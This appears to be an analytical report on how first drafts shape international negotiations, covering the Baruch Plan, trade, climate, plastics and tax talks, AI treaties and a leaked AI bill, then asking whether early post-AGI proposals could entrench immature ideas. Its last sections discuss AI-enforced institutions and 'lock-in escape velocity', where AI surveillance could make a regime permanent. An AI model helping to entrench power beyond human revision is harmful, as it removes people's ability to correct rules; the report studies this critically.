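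Campaigners have attacked the paper much as they attacked the Geneva drafts. Cordano replies that a treaty must be acceptable to everybody. In its press release *A Gut Punch*, the environmental group Ocean Conservancy expects negotiators to use his text when formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027. Cordano has at least avoided the timing problem, because governments will have had months to study the text. CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reports that he is hopeful about that session, but he faces the same dispute over production that stopped his predecessor.

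### The atomic energy plan, 1946

A great power backed the first proposal for international control of atomic energy, and it won a large majority, but it produced no treaty. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created a commission to propose controls. Its members were the eleven countries then on the Security Council, plus Canada. At its first meeting, on 14 June, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan.

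Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mining onwards, and license and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. Baruch had started from a report by a State Department committee and added punishments for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

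Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before working out controls. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before inspectors could check any other country.

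At the end of December the commission approved the substance of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved little, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and his scientists tested their first weapon four years later.

Historians disagree about whether a softer text could have succeeded. Baruch's stand on the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse, but a government determined to have its own bomb would probably have refused anyway. Some of the plan's ideas returned in a weaker form in the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear material but does not own the world's uranium mines or reactors.

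### The UN tax convention

A UN committee is negotiating a convention on how countries share the right to tax companies that operate across borders. Many developing countries think the existing rules, which come largely from the OECD and bilateral treaties, favour rich countries. Bajpai (2026), in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, traces the talks to a General Assembly resolution that African governments, led by Nigeria, put forward in 2022. Only eight countries voted against the committee's terms of reference, but they included Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which has said it will reject the result.

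The committee published a zero draft on 21 July 2026, 13 days before delegates met in New York to negotiate it. Auz and ElBadrawi, who followed the session for the Center for Economic and Social Rights, a campaign group, count 26 articles in the draft. But the article numbers go up to 28 in *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026), by the campaign group Tax Justice Network.

The zero draft was the first full text, but earlier outlines existed. In *Towards a UN Framework Convention on Tax Cooperation* (2025), the tax scholar Hongler criticised an October 2025 outline as imprecise and for not explaining how the convention's institutions would work. The co-lead, the official in charge of drafting, issued another outline in January. Some of the main disputes in August were about what had changed since these earlier versions.

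| Issue | Earlier version | Zero draft, July 2026 | Reactions in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may tax a company | Places where "economic activities take place" are among those with a right to tax | A fair allocation reflects "real economic contribution", and the list of places omits economic activity | India, China, Norway and the African Group wanted economic activity restored |
| Article 5 on existing tax treaties | States must act, including by renegotiating treaties that conflict with the article | States "explore and pursue" cooperative approaches | The African Group wanted the duty back, while Germany welcomed its removal |
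| Very wealthy people | States "develop and implement" measures | States "cooperate to enhance" them | The African Group, India and Brazil wanted the stronger verbs |

The first row follows the wording in the UN's *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026). As at Camp David, stronger language came before the first official draft, and a researcher who started from that draft would miss it.

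Some of the duty to renegotiate remained in Article 21, which required states to align their old tax treaties with the convention and to renegotiate a treaty in good faith if the other party asked. Zambia, speaking for the African Group, objected that making renegotiation depend on a request undermined the duty to align, since a state could delay by not asking. Eighteen countries, including Germany, Japan and China, wanted to delete or weaken these provisions.

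It also mattered that the draft did not say how the convention's governing conference would take decisions. The African Group wanted a simple majority, and most European states wanted consensus. The secretariat then explained that, under established practice, decisions are taken by consensus if the text does not specify a rule. Auz and ElBadrawi concluded that supporters of majority voting would have to get it written into the text, while opponents could leave the omission in place.

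Approval at one stage can protect wording at the next. The co-lead had copied the objectives and principles from the terms of reference. When Norway proposed moving them to the preamble, India and the African Group objected, and the chair advised delegates to stay close to what the General Assembly had approved. According to Tax Justice Network, Italy replied that governments had never agreed to those passages by consensus.

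Delegates attacked the zero draft from both sides, as they had in Geneva, but kept it as their working text, perhaps because they had another year to change it. The voting rule may also have helped. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports that the official in charge of talks on a cross-border services protocol said the committee would try for consensus and otherwise decide by majority. That official had also written a new draft because neither the European nor the African alternative had enough support. Some European delegates responded by asking for the right to choose which provisions would apply to them.

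A revised convention followed on 16 November. CESR's *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* reports that it met some of the states' demands but left several of the most important questions open. Tax Justice Network's running log of the talks, *UN tax convention* (2025), records that the revision deleted the definition of illicit financial flows. In August, several European and Asian governments had wanted that definition to exclude legal tax avoidance, so the deletion moved the text towards the position of a minority that could stay out of the treaty.

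The sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November and runs until 10 December. According to Tax Justice Network, several European countries questioned in the first week whether the convention needed its own article on exchanging tax information, while the African Group, India and Brazil defended the article. Ireland, speaking for the 27 EU members, again asked for a convention that complements existing rules. Three more sessions will follow in 2027, and the final texts are due at the General Assembly that September.

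### Four chairs and their room for manoeuvre

Blavoukos and Bourantonis (2015), in *Issue Salience and Controversy*, examined four UN negotiations. They expected chairs to find it harder to pursue their own aims when an issue is salient (important to the parties) and controversial (hard to settle by compromise), because governments then watch the chair more closely.

In 1997 the Malaysian president of the General Assembly proposed a three-stage plan to enlarge the Security Council. The first two stages, settling the formula and choosing the new permanent members, would need only a simple majority. The president had met representatives of 165 of the UN's 185 members, but many non-aligned countries accused him of presenting his own plan as the agreed middle ground. The working group, which operated by consensus, shelved the plan. The study also counts the second case, Engo's 1977 seabed text,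 as a failure for the chair.

The chairs succeeded in the other two cases. In 1974 the Algerian president of the UN General Assembly ruled that South Africa's delegation could not take part in its work, although earlier presidents had let it stay. Western countries challenged the ruling, and the Assembly upheld it by 91 votes to 22, with 10 abstentions. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union, as joint chairs of an 18-nation disarmament committee, steered it away from general disarmament and towards a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They set a deadline of March 1968, presented drafts with little real negotiation, and added some concessions shortly before the deadline.

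The expectation therefore held in two cases out of four. Blavoukos and Bourantonis attribute the exceptions to decision rules and to political capital, which is the support or national power behind a chair. Algeria could rely on a friendly majority. In the disarmament committee, few members were willing to defy both superpowers at once. That committee required unanimity, so its voting rule cannot explain the superpowers' success.

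These explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the results, so they can't use the same four cases to test them. The researchers also acknowledge that they deliberately chose negotiations in which the chair's intervention had caused concern. All four issues were highly salient and controversial, and testing whether salience restrains chairs would also require cases in which it was low.

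Counting Engo's text as a failure is also debatable, because it remained the basis for the talks.

### What the cases have in common

| Draft | Who authorised the drafter | When it appeared | Whether the main groups saw their positions in it | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunkel, 1991 | The trade negotiators | Two years before the end | Yes, in part | High for most countries |
| Danish text, 2009 | Nobody outside Denmark | Leaked on the second day | Not most developing countries | Low, since the official drafts remained |
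| Plastics, August 2025 | The negotiating committee | A day before the planned close | Neither side did | Low for oil producers |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | The US government | First meeting | Ten of 12 members accepted it | Low for the Soviet Union |
| Tax convention, July 2026 | The committee, under a General Assembly mandate | 14 months before the deadline | Both sides in part | Low for countries that gain from existing treaties |

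A first draft can fail even when its author has the authority to write it, as Vayas did, or majority support, as Baruch did. In the alternating-offers model, a proposer gains most by presenting a text too late for anyone to make a counteroffer. Vayas presented his draft very late, but the model assumes that refusal leaves everyone with nothing. Delegates in Geneva could refuse and still keep the status quo and the hope of another session.

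How much countries stood to lose by refusing a draft is the factor that best fits the outcomes. It is also the easiest to misuse, because one can assume after any rejection that the countries refusing had little to lose. The explanation is informative only if evidence of what they stood to lose comes from before the refusal. Such evidence exists for the Soviet bomb programme of 1945 and for the oil producers' long opposition to production limits. It is weaker for Copenhagen, where many of the poorest countries badly wanted an agreement and objected anyway.

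All of these issues were highly salient and controversial, so those factors cannot explain why three drafts failed and Dunkel's succeeded. The three failures are consistent with Blavoukos and Bourantonis's claim, but Dunkel's success is not, since he too needed consensus. However, Dunkel was an international official who represented no country, and the study covers only national representatives, though Blavoukos and Bourantonis think its conclusions apply more widely. Baruch was not a chair, and there is no good evidence that Vayas was pursuing Ecuador's interests, so only the Danish case comes close to a fair test of the claim.

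A single case can disprove a rule that allows no exceptions. Dunkel's draft shows that a chair's compromise can succeed on a divisive subject under consensus, and Vayas's shows that an official mandate doesn't guarantee acceptance. But five cases can't show how often drafts fail or how much each factor matters. Even if every question had only a yes or no answer, four questions would give 16 possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them.

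A trait may also appear to explain the outcomes by coincidence. If a draft is as likely to have an irrelevant trait as not, the chance that the one success has it and all three failures lack it is (1/2)⁴, or one in 16. Someone who checked 16 such traits would expect to find one that appeared to explain all four outcomes.

Whether a draft counts as a failure also depends on when it is judged. A study that ended in early 1992 might have listed Dunkel's draft among the failures, and the plastics talks could still produce a treaty. The tax convention allows a fairer test because the four questions can be answered before the result is known. The answers suggest that a majority could adopt a text in 2027 and that several rich countries would stay outside it, as happened at first with the rules on seabed mining. If those countries join instead, how little they stood to lose by refusing will have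 been a poor guide to their decision.

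## First drafts in AI agreements so far

Governments have finished two international texts on AI whose drafts are now public. A committee chair drafted the Council of Europe treaty adopted in May 2024, and two co-facilitators drafted the UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In 2022 its Committee on Artificial Intelligence began work on what became the first binding treaty on AI. The United States, Canada and Japan took part as non-voting observers.

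The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, produced two opening texts. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), dated 30 June, was meant only for delegations. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) followed in January and became public a month later. After a first reading, the chair issued the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in July. Negotiators finished in March 2024. The table compares both opening texts with the treaty as published by the Council of Europe (2024).

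| Provision | Zero draft, June 2022 | Revised zero draft, January 2023 | Treaty, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered on the same terms as public bodies | Covered on the same terms, where human rights, democracy or the rule of law are at issue | Covered when acting for public authorities; otherwise each state chooses how to address the risks |
| National security | Only national defence excluded | Only national defence excluded | Defence excluded, and states need not apply the treaty to protecting national security |
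| Bans | Some practices banned outright; states must be able to ban others | States must provide for the possibility of a moratorium or ban | States must assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

The drafts don't record who asked for each change. The fullest account, Hoxtell's (2025) in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, relies heavily on interviews with people close to the talks.

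The United States made clear from the start that it could accept binding rules only for governments and for firms working on their behalf. Congress was still debating its own approach, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. The United States therefore wanted the treaty to cover private companies only in states that opted in. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU's members, wanted companies covered unless a state opted out. The talks stalled over this in January 2024. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies.

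Hoxtell describes the result as a victory for the opt-in. The wording is a little stronger than an opt-in, because a state must address the risks companies create. It must also declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's main chapters to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Commission won this declaration requirement. PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly, still called the special treatment of the private sector "a significant loophole" and urged member states to apply the treaty to companies in full.

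The declarations made so far show how much choice the wording gives parties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three. Norway will apply the main chapters to companies, the EU will do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine will take other, unspecified measures.

In a reversal of roles with the EU, the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI, partly so that governments that abuse human rights could not join without accepting limits on those uses. EU governments had insisted on exempting national security from the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States eventually gave way. Campaign groups secured a qualification that exempt activities are to be consistent with international law, including human rights law.

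In both disputes, the chair's opening text favoured the side that lost. The EU wanted companies covered and the United States wanted no exemption for national security, and the text met both demands. The winner in each dispute could point to a constraint at home that its negotiators had no power to remove. Berge and Stiansen's interviews suggested that the same kind of constraint helps American officials defend their model investment treaty.

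The outcome on companies also fits what the proposal models predict about outside options. The United States had no vote, but it could decline to sign, and many European governments cared more about wide membership than about strict terms. A weak treaty also mattered less to them because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU regardless. The opening text may still have had some effect. If the chair had begun with a treaty covering only public authorities, the Commission might not have obtained even the duty to address risks from private actors.

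The largest change to the bans came before serious negotiations began, as with the settlement freeze at Camp David. The 2022 draft would have stopped public authorities from using biometrics to identify or categorise people or to infer their emotions. It would also have banned social scoring that decides who gets essential services. By January 2023 the chair had removed the whole list of bans. The Commission had been slowing the talks until it received its mandate in November 2022, and serious negotiations started only the following spring. The chair may have been responding to written comments that several member states had already sent, which Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* published with the leaked draft. Campaign groups including Access Now pressed for explicit bans, but Hoxtell does not identify the governments that opposed such bans.

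The remaining clause became weaker during the negotiations. The 2023 version would have required every state to make a ban legally possible. The final treaty requires a state only to consider whether it needs a ban, and only for uses that it itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### Wording that survived in the treaty

The final treaty kept much of the structure of the chair's draft, including general principles, remedies for people harmed by AI systems, a duty to manage risks, and regular meetings of the parties. One article, which lets states give people more protection than the treaty requires, survived word for word. But a very similar sentence appears in the Council's 1981 data protection convention, so the chair was probably reusing a standard clause.

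The structure may also be older than the chair's draft. Hoxtell traces the treaty's building blocks to a December 2021 report by an earlier committee, which included the Council's members and observers such as the United States. If governments had largely settled the outline by then, foresight about what they would accept explains its survival better than any power of the first draft.

The definition of an AI system changed twice. The 2022 draft described a "machine-based system" that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The 2023 draft instead described an algorithmic system that performs functions associated with human intelligence. The treaty returned to a "machine-based system" and a similar list of outputs. How much of the chair's definition seems to have survived therefore depends on which draft is compared with the treaty. The more likely source of the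 treaty's wording is the OECD's definition, which it follows almost word for word. Companies had asked for a definition in line with the OECD's.

The treaty dropped or weakened some of the 2023 draft's protections for individuals. The draft gave people a right to human review when an AI system takes or substantially informs a decision affecting their human rights. The treaty offers "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" under existing law and does not mention human review. The draft also gave people a right to know that they were dealing with a machine, but the treaty only requires states to "seek to ensure" that people are told, "as appropriate for the context".

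The concessions brought in signatures, including the United States' in September 2024. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026, which made it the first party, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Hoxtell thinks it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under President Trump. The other governments may have weakened the rules on companies for a country that never becomes bound by them.

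### The UN panel and dialogue

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on how these would work. They consulted governments in January and February 2025 and summarised the main ideas in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). They issued a zero draft on 19 March. After four revisions, the General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote on 26 August.

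The table uses the zero draft paragraphs that the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced with its comments. Details of the final version come from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) and from *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

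| Feature | Zero draft, March 2025 | Resolution, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20 experts and a separate committee of 40 advisers | One panel of 40 |
| Selection | Secretary-General appoints the experts; Assembly elects the advisers, with equal seats for each region | Secretary-General recommends 40 people; Assembly appoints them |
| Co-chairs | Secretary-General appoints two of the experts | Panel elects two of its members |
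| Mandate | Assess AI's opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts | Synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts |
| Annual report | Summarises key research trends | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| Staff | A secretariat drawing on several UN bodies | Support "within existing resources and mandates" |

The panel and the dialogue survived, but governments had agreed to create them before anyone wrote the zero draft. The plan for two committees is a better test of the first draft's influence because the Compact had not required it. That plan disappeared within two months. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that the first revision, dated 15 May, proposed a single panel of 40 members chosen by an Independent Appointment Committee of 20. The Secretary-General would appoint half of the committee, and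 member states would nominate and elect the rest.

The appointment committee stayed in the draft for less than three weeks. Under the second revision, which the United Nations (2025) published in early June, the Secretary-General would instead recommend a list of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. Global Partners Digital (2025), a human rights organisation that had welcomed the committee, called the second revision "a clear regression".

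The final arrangement kept several pieces of the zero draft, including the number 40, the Secretary-General's role in choosing and the Assembly's role in approving, but their effect had changed. In March the Assembly would have elected 40 advisers while the Secretary-General alone picked the 20 experts who controlled the panel's work. By August the Assembly had a say over every member but had to work from the Secretary-General's list. The published versions do not show which governments wanted this change.

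The dispute over selection continued after adoption without a vote. According to Minkara (2026), the Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the first members. The Secretary-General had chosen them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. Inquirer Plus reports that an American representative objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the panel was chosen, and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

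Governments found it harder to agree on what the dialogue should produce than on its structure. The zero draft provided only for a summary by the co-chairs of each meeting. In June, the third revision proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. In July, the fourth reduced this to a negotiated declaration of "common understandings on priority areas". The final resolution asks the co-chairs of the second dialogue to hold consultations on such understandings, to inform a later review of the Compact. CADE considers this the most significant change from the fourth revision. On this issue, the final text is closer to the zero draft than to the third revision.

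The military exclusion became more explicit over the summer. None of the 23 numbered paragraphs that ICC reproduced from the zero draft mentions military AI. The second revision noted that the Compact concerned the non-military domain. The third, from the United Nations (2025), added that the resolution "does not touch" the military development or use of AI. The fourth, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the dialogue. Governments in the Council of Europe talks also protected their security activities more than the first draft had.

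### A lobbyist's comments on the UN draft

At first glance, the Chamber of Commerce's comments on the UN zero draft seem to have influenced the outcome. The Chamber asked for the text to state clearly that the panel would not conduct new research, and the panel's final mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research. The Chamber also wanted the dialogue described as a platform for "governments and all relevant stakeholders", and the dialogue is now open to both.

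But the Chamber had taken the phrase about stakeholders from the Global Digital Compact, which governments had already approved. Delegates who disliked the zero draft's wording had an obvious reason to return to the Compact's, whether or not they had read the Chamber's comments. Limiting a scientific panel to existing research is also common, and the UN's climate panel has long worked that way. To meet Betsill and Corell's test of influence, the Chamber would need evidence that its submission changed a delegation's position.

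The Chamber also did not get everything it wanted. It had praised the 20-member expert committee as small and agile, but governments replaced it with a body twice the size.

### Drafts still seeking a negotiation

Other authors have drafted agreements before any government has agreed to negotiate. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a seed document written as treaty articles. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability.

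Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until it could continue safely. States would cap the computing power used to train AI models, track the specialised chips that training requires, and prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Much of the text concerns verification because the authors assume that the parties will not trust one another. They also assume that training needs large numbers of chips that inspectors can find. They believed the plan would work if states adopted it at once, but warned that better training methods could weaken it.

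The authors acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist. Like the atomic energy plan of 1946, the draft depends on a rival's consent, but its authors, unlike Baruch, had no government backing.

Britain's proposal has a government's backing but much less detail. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always control AI. The announcement by the UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says that Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. This list doesn't include a cap on training or a register of chips, so it gives no sign that Britain has adopted the superintelligence draft's main provisions.

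The Manchester Compact assumes that governments competing over AI still share an interest in keeping it under human control. That principle is broad enough for many states to endorse, as the Council of Europe's principles were, but disagreement would probably start once someone defined "control". Britain can expect some influence over the agenda as G20 chair, but the G20 works by consensus, which limits how far a chair can move a text towards its own preferences.

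Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The EU did roughly the opposite in the Council of Europe talks, waiting until its own AI Act was advanced enough to guide its position. Without a domestic AI law, Britain will have more freedom to compromise, but it will have no tested text to copy from and won't be able to cite its own law as a reason to refuse concessions.

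### Anthropic's bill in Congress

A recent American bill is a useful domestic comparison because a company it would regulate wrote the draft. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had been circulating the bill confidentially in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October 2026.

The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would let evaluators test models without a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

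A company in this position could gain an advantage, as merger drafters seem to, if busy congressional staff argue over the most visible clauses and accept the rest. But Congress did not have to work from Anthropic's bill. Legislators already had another bill to compare it with, and publication gave critics a chance to object before the wording had any official status. The promised revision of the state-law clause suggests that their objections had some effect.

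If Congress eventually requires the government to go to court before blocking a model, the requirement's resemblance to Anthropic's bill will not show that the company caused it. Better evidence would be a record showing that congressional staff started from Anthropic's clause and rejected a stricter alternative because they had no time to work out its details.

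## Could early post-AGI proposals entrench immature ideas?

Governments can still change the AI agreements they have made so far. The Council of Europe treaty is not yet in force, and the UN General Assembly can redesign its scientific panel with another resolution. Rules made around the arrival of AGI might be much harder to undo, and the people proposing such rules today could be badly wrong. The worry that their proposals will entrench immature ideas rests on five premises:

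1. Governments may negotiate lasting rules quickly, around the time AGI arrives.
2. Negotiators in a hurry will borrow text that already exists.
3. Borrowed text will survive the bargaining.
4. The resulting rules will be hard to revise.
5. Today's ideas are worse than those that will be available later.

A proposal written today does this kind of damage only if all five hold. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are:

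Chance that all five hold = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 17%

Multiplying the probabilities of the five premises gives the whole chain a 59% chance if each premise is 90% likely, 17% if each is 70% likely, and 3% if each is 50% likely. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show why someone can find every premise plausible and still think the whole chain unlikely. Even a 17% chance would be serious if the rules lasted for centuries.

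### How fast governments might act

States can make major decisions quickly and with very little knowledge. Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in June 1494, fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first Atlantic voyage, and divided the lands beyond Europe between them. They had no useful maps of the far side of the ocean, and Columbus believed he had reached Asia.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a reason to expect this again. They argue that if AI takes over most research, a century of technological progress could happen in a decade, and questions such as who owns the solar system's resources would become urgent. But they warn that treaties can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence would not necessarily speed this up much.

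The number of parties probably matters most to how quickly they reach agreement. Camp David took 13 days and Tordesillas 15 months, each with two principal parties, while the Law of the Sea conference lasted nine years. A quick deal between the United States and China, or between a government and its AI companies, is easy to imagine. A treaty agreed by consensus among 190 states within a few weeks would have no precedent among the large conferences described earlier.

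Some of the hurry could be deliberate. MacAskill (2026) proposes in *Idea* that once experts confirm that AI has passed an agreed technical threshold, the United States should pause frontier AI development for a month and host an international convention. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* describes a similar plan, in which delegates from every country would have one month to write a constitution for the post-AGI world, covering matters such as the rights of AIs and the division of space. The alternating-offers model predicts a large advantage for the first proposer when nobody has time to prepare a reply. A one-month convention could easily create those conditions, even if its hosts didn't intend to.

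In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects a slower sequence, in which AGI first disrupts jobs and politics and superintelligence follows after a period "best measured in years at least". Governments would be ready to take drastic measures during that period but would also have time to write new proposals. If Leicht is right about the timing, texts written before AGI will face competition from better-informed ones.

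### What hurried negotiators would borrow

Haste makes drafters reuse text. Merger lawyers stayed closer to their templates when news of a deal leaked, and Canada's agreement with Peru still mentioned Colombia. This evidence should transfer fairly well to post-AGI proposals, because officials facing a deadline are as short of time as merger lawyers.

It is much less clear that negotiators would borrow from an outsider. States mostly copy treaties they have already signed, and model treaties written by outside institutions had little effect on the overall wording of later investment treaties. A hurried delegation would probably start with its own government's laws and existing arms-control agreements.

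Outsiders may have a better chance of shaping treaties on new subjects. Investment negotiators had hundreds of precedents to draw on, but negotiators of a treaty on the rights of digital minds would have almost none. Only one outside model clearly contributed wording to later investment treaties, and that wording was a clause that no earlier treaty contained.

AI companies already write model specifications, which set out how their systems should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse think early work on these could set standards for the superintelligent advisers that leaders later consult. A phrase in a specification could therefore affect a treaty by shaping the advice diplomats receive, even if no diplomat copies it.

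### Clauses that nobody thinks worth a fight

Negotiators rewrite clauses when they see a reason to. They dropped the Council of Europe's list of banned practices within seven months and the UN's plan for two scientific committees within two months. Most of the prominent questions about a post-AGI world, such as who controls the military AI, would attract at least as much attention, so a seed document's answers would be unlikely to survive unless powerful states already agreed with them.

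The danger is greater for provisions that look unimportant at the time. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay by William MacAskill, cites the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies". This wording makes the other bodies in the solar system sound like an afterthought, though they hold vastly more resources than the Moon. MacAskill suggests that a new space law could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and that an advocate might get such a clause in "without much pushback".

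This happens because proposing an amendment takes effort. In the three-state example, Midland lost 12 points by preparing one. Suppose Midland would lose 5,000 points from a poorly worded clause on asteroids if large-scale mining began. If its officials put the chance of that at one in a thousand, their expected loss is five points, which is less than 12, so they leave the clause alone. If the true chance is one in ten, the expected loss is 500 points, and they have made a serious mistake even though they weren't careless.

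The premise that early proposals survive is therefore strongest where few people examine them. A good clause could get through as easily as a bad one, which is why the idea appeals to MacAskill. But when a clause passes because nobody examined it, people who might have found its flaws never had the chance.

### Rules that an AI enforces

Ordinary treaties are hard to revise, but revision is rarely impossible. Governments rewrote the seabed rules only 12 years after adopting them, because rich states had stayed out and mining had not begun. Neither condition would hold for an early post-AGI agreement if the strongest powers had all joined and its rules had already distributed something valuable.

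AGI could add a new obstacle. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make extremely stable institutions feasible. An institution could store its goals digitally, correct copying errors and keep backups in many places. When a new situation arose, it could have a fresh copy of its original AI decide what to do, since that copy would have had no chance to drift from those goals. It could also ask many AIs with different experiences and follow the majority.

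They think such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. They claim only that this is feasible, and accept that almost no one might choose to create an institution that its founders couldn't change later. It would also require AI that reliably pursues the goals its designers intend, which they say nobody yet knows how to build.

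Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, applies the argument to treaties. Two countries could agree that all their military and law-enforcement AIs must obey a treaty, then verify this by inspecting the AIs' internal workings. MacAskill compares consulting the original AI to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A perfectly loyal interpreter would preserve the drafters' misunderstandings along with their intentions, because it would not quietly give old phrases new meanings as human judges can.

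A regime might also become permanent without planning to. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are very likely to hold power for ten years use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. After n steps they have held power for 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years. Whether the regime becomes permanent depends on how the risk of failure changes from one step to the next. The table shows this for a regime whose first step has a 10% chance of failing.

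| Steps | Years covered | Chance of lasting if every step has a 10% risk | Chance if the risk halves at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 7 | 1,270 | 48% | 81% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | About 10.5 million | 12% | 81% |

If the risk is the same at each step, the regime eventually falls, though it has nearly an even chance of outlasting every government in history. It can become permanent only if each step makes the next one safer. MacAskill gives reasons it might, including AI surveillance, an end to disruptive inventions and leaders who do not die. This is hard to test against history because no past ruler had such tools.

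A rule that is hard to repeal can also become irrelevant. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to regulate home taping but became mostly obsolete almost at once because of the personal computer. A treaty enforced by ordinary means could become obsolete in the same way. The premise about revision is therefore weak for a normal treaty and strong for one that AI systems enforce, and a proposal's author can choose which kind to recommend.

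### Whether later ideas will be better

Current ideas about a post-AGI world are probably immature. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, MacAskill described the current vision of how people would live alongside trillions of AIs as "just a void". MacAskill and Moorhouse add that someone in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the next century's problems, even if they had tried hard. Advances in fields such as ethics and the study of consciousness might show that drafters are now asking the wrong questions, as well as giving the wrong answers.

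Better understanding doesn't guarantee better agreements, however. Leicht expects AGI to cause unemployment, international rivalry and confusion in government, and thinks these could make sound policy nearly impossible.

They may also have lost the chance to make a fair deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that rivals can agree to share the gains from superintelligence only while neither knows who will develop it first. Suppose one country has an 80% chance of developing it first and the other 20%. Suppose also that each country values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, a common way to represent extra wealth mattering less to the rich.

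| | Value of a guaranteed share | Expected value of racing for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite (80%) | √0.8 = 0.89 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 |
| Underdog (20%) | √0.2 = 0.45 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |

Both prefer to guarantee the shares in advance, but once the race is over, the winner would rather keep everything (1) than accept 0.89 or 0.45. The example assumes the promise would bind the winner, which is the hardest part.

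The premise that early ideas will be immature holds best for questions that depend on knowledge, such as which digital minds can suffer. It holds less well for governments' promises not to dominate one another, which they already understand well enough to make and may be less willing to make later.

### The historical case for seed documents

Some people accept most of the worry and conclude that anyone with good ideas should publish seed documents now. They expect future leaders to be confused, distracted and short of time, so those leaders might copy a ready text, or settle on it because each side expects the other to know it. The first documents could set a moral minimum by ruling out futures that almost everybody rejects, such as rule by an immortal dictator.

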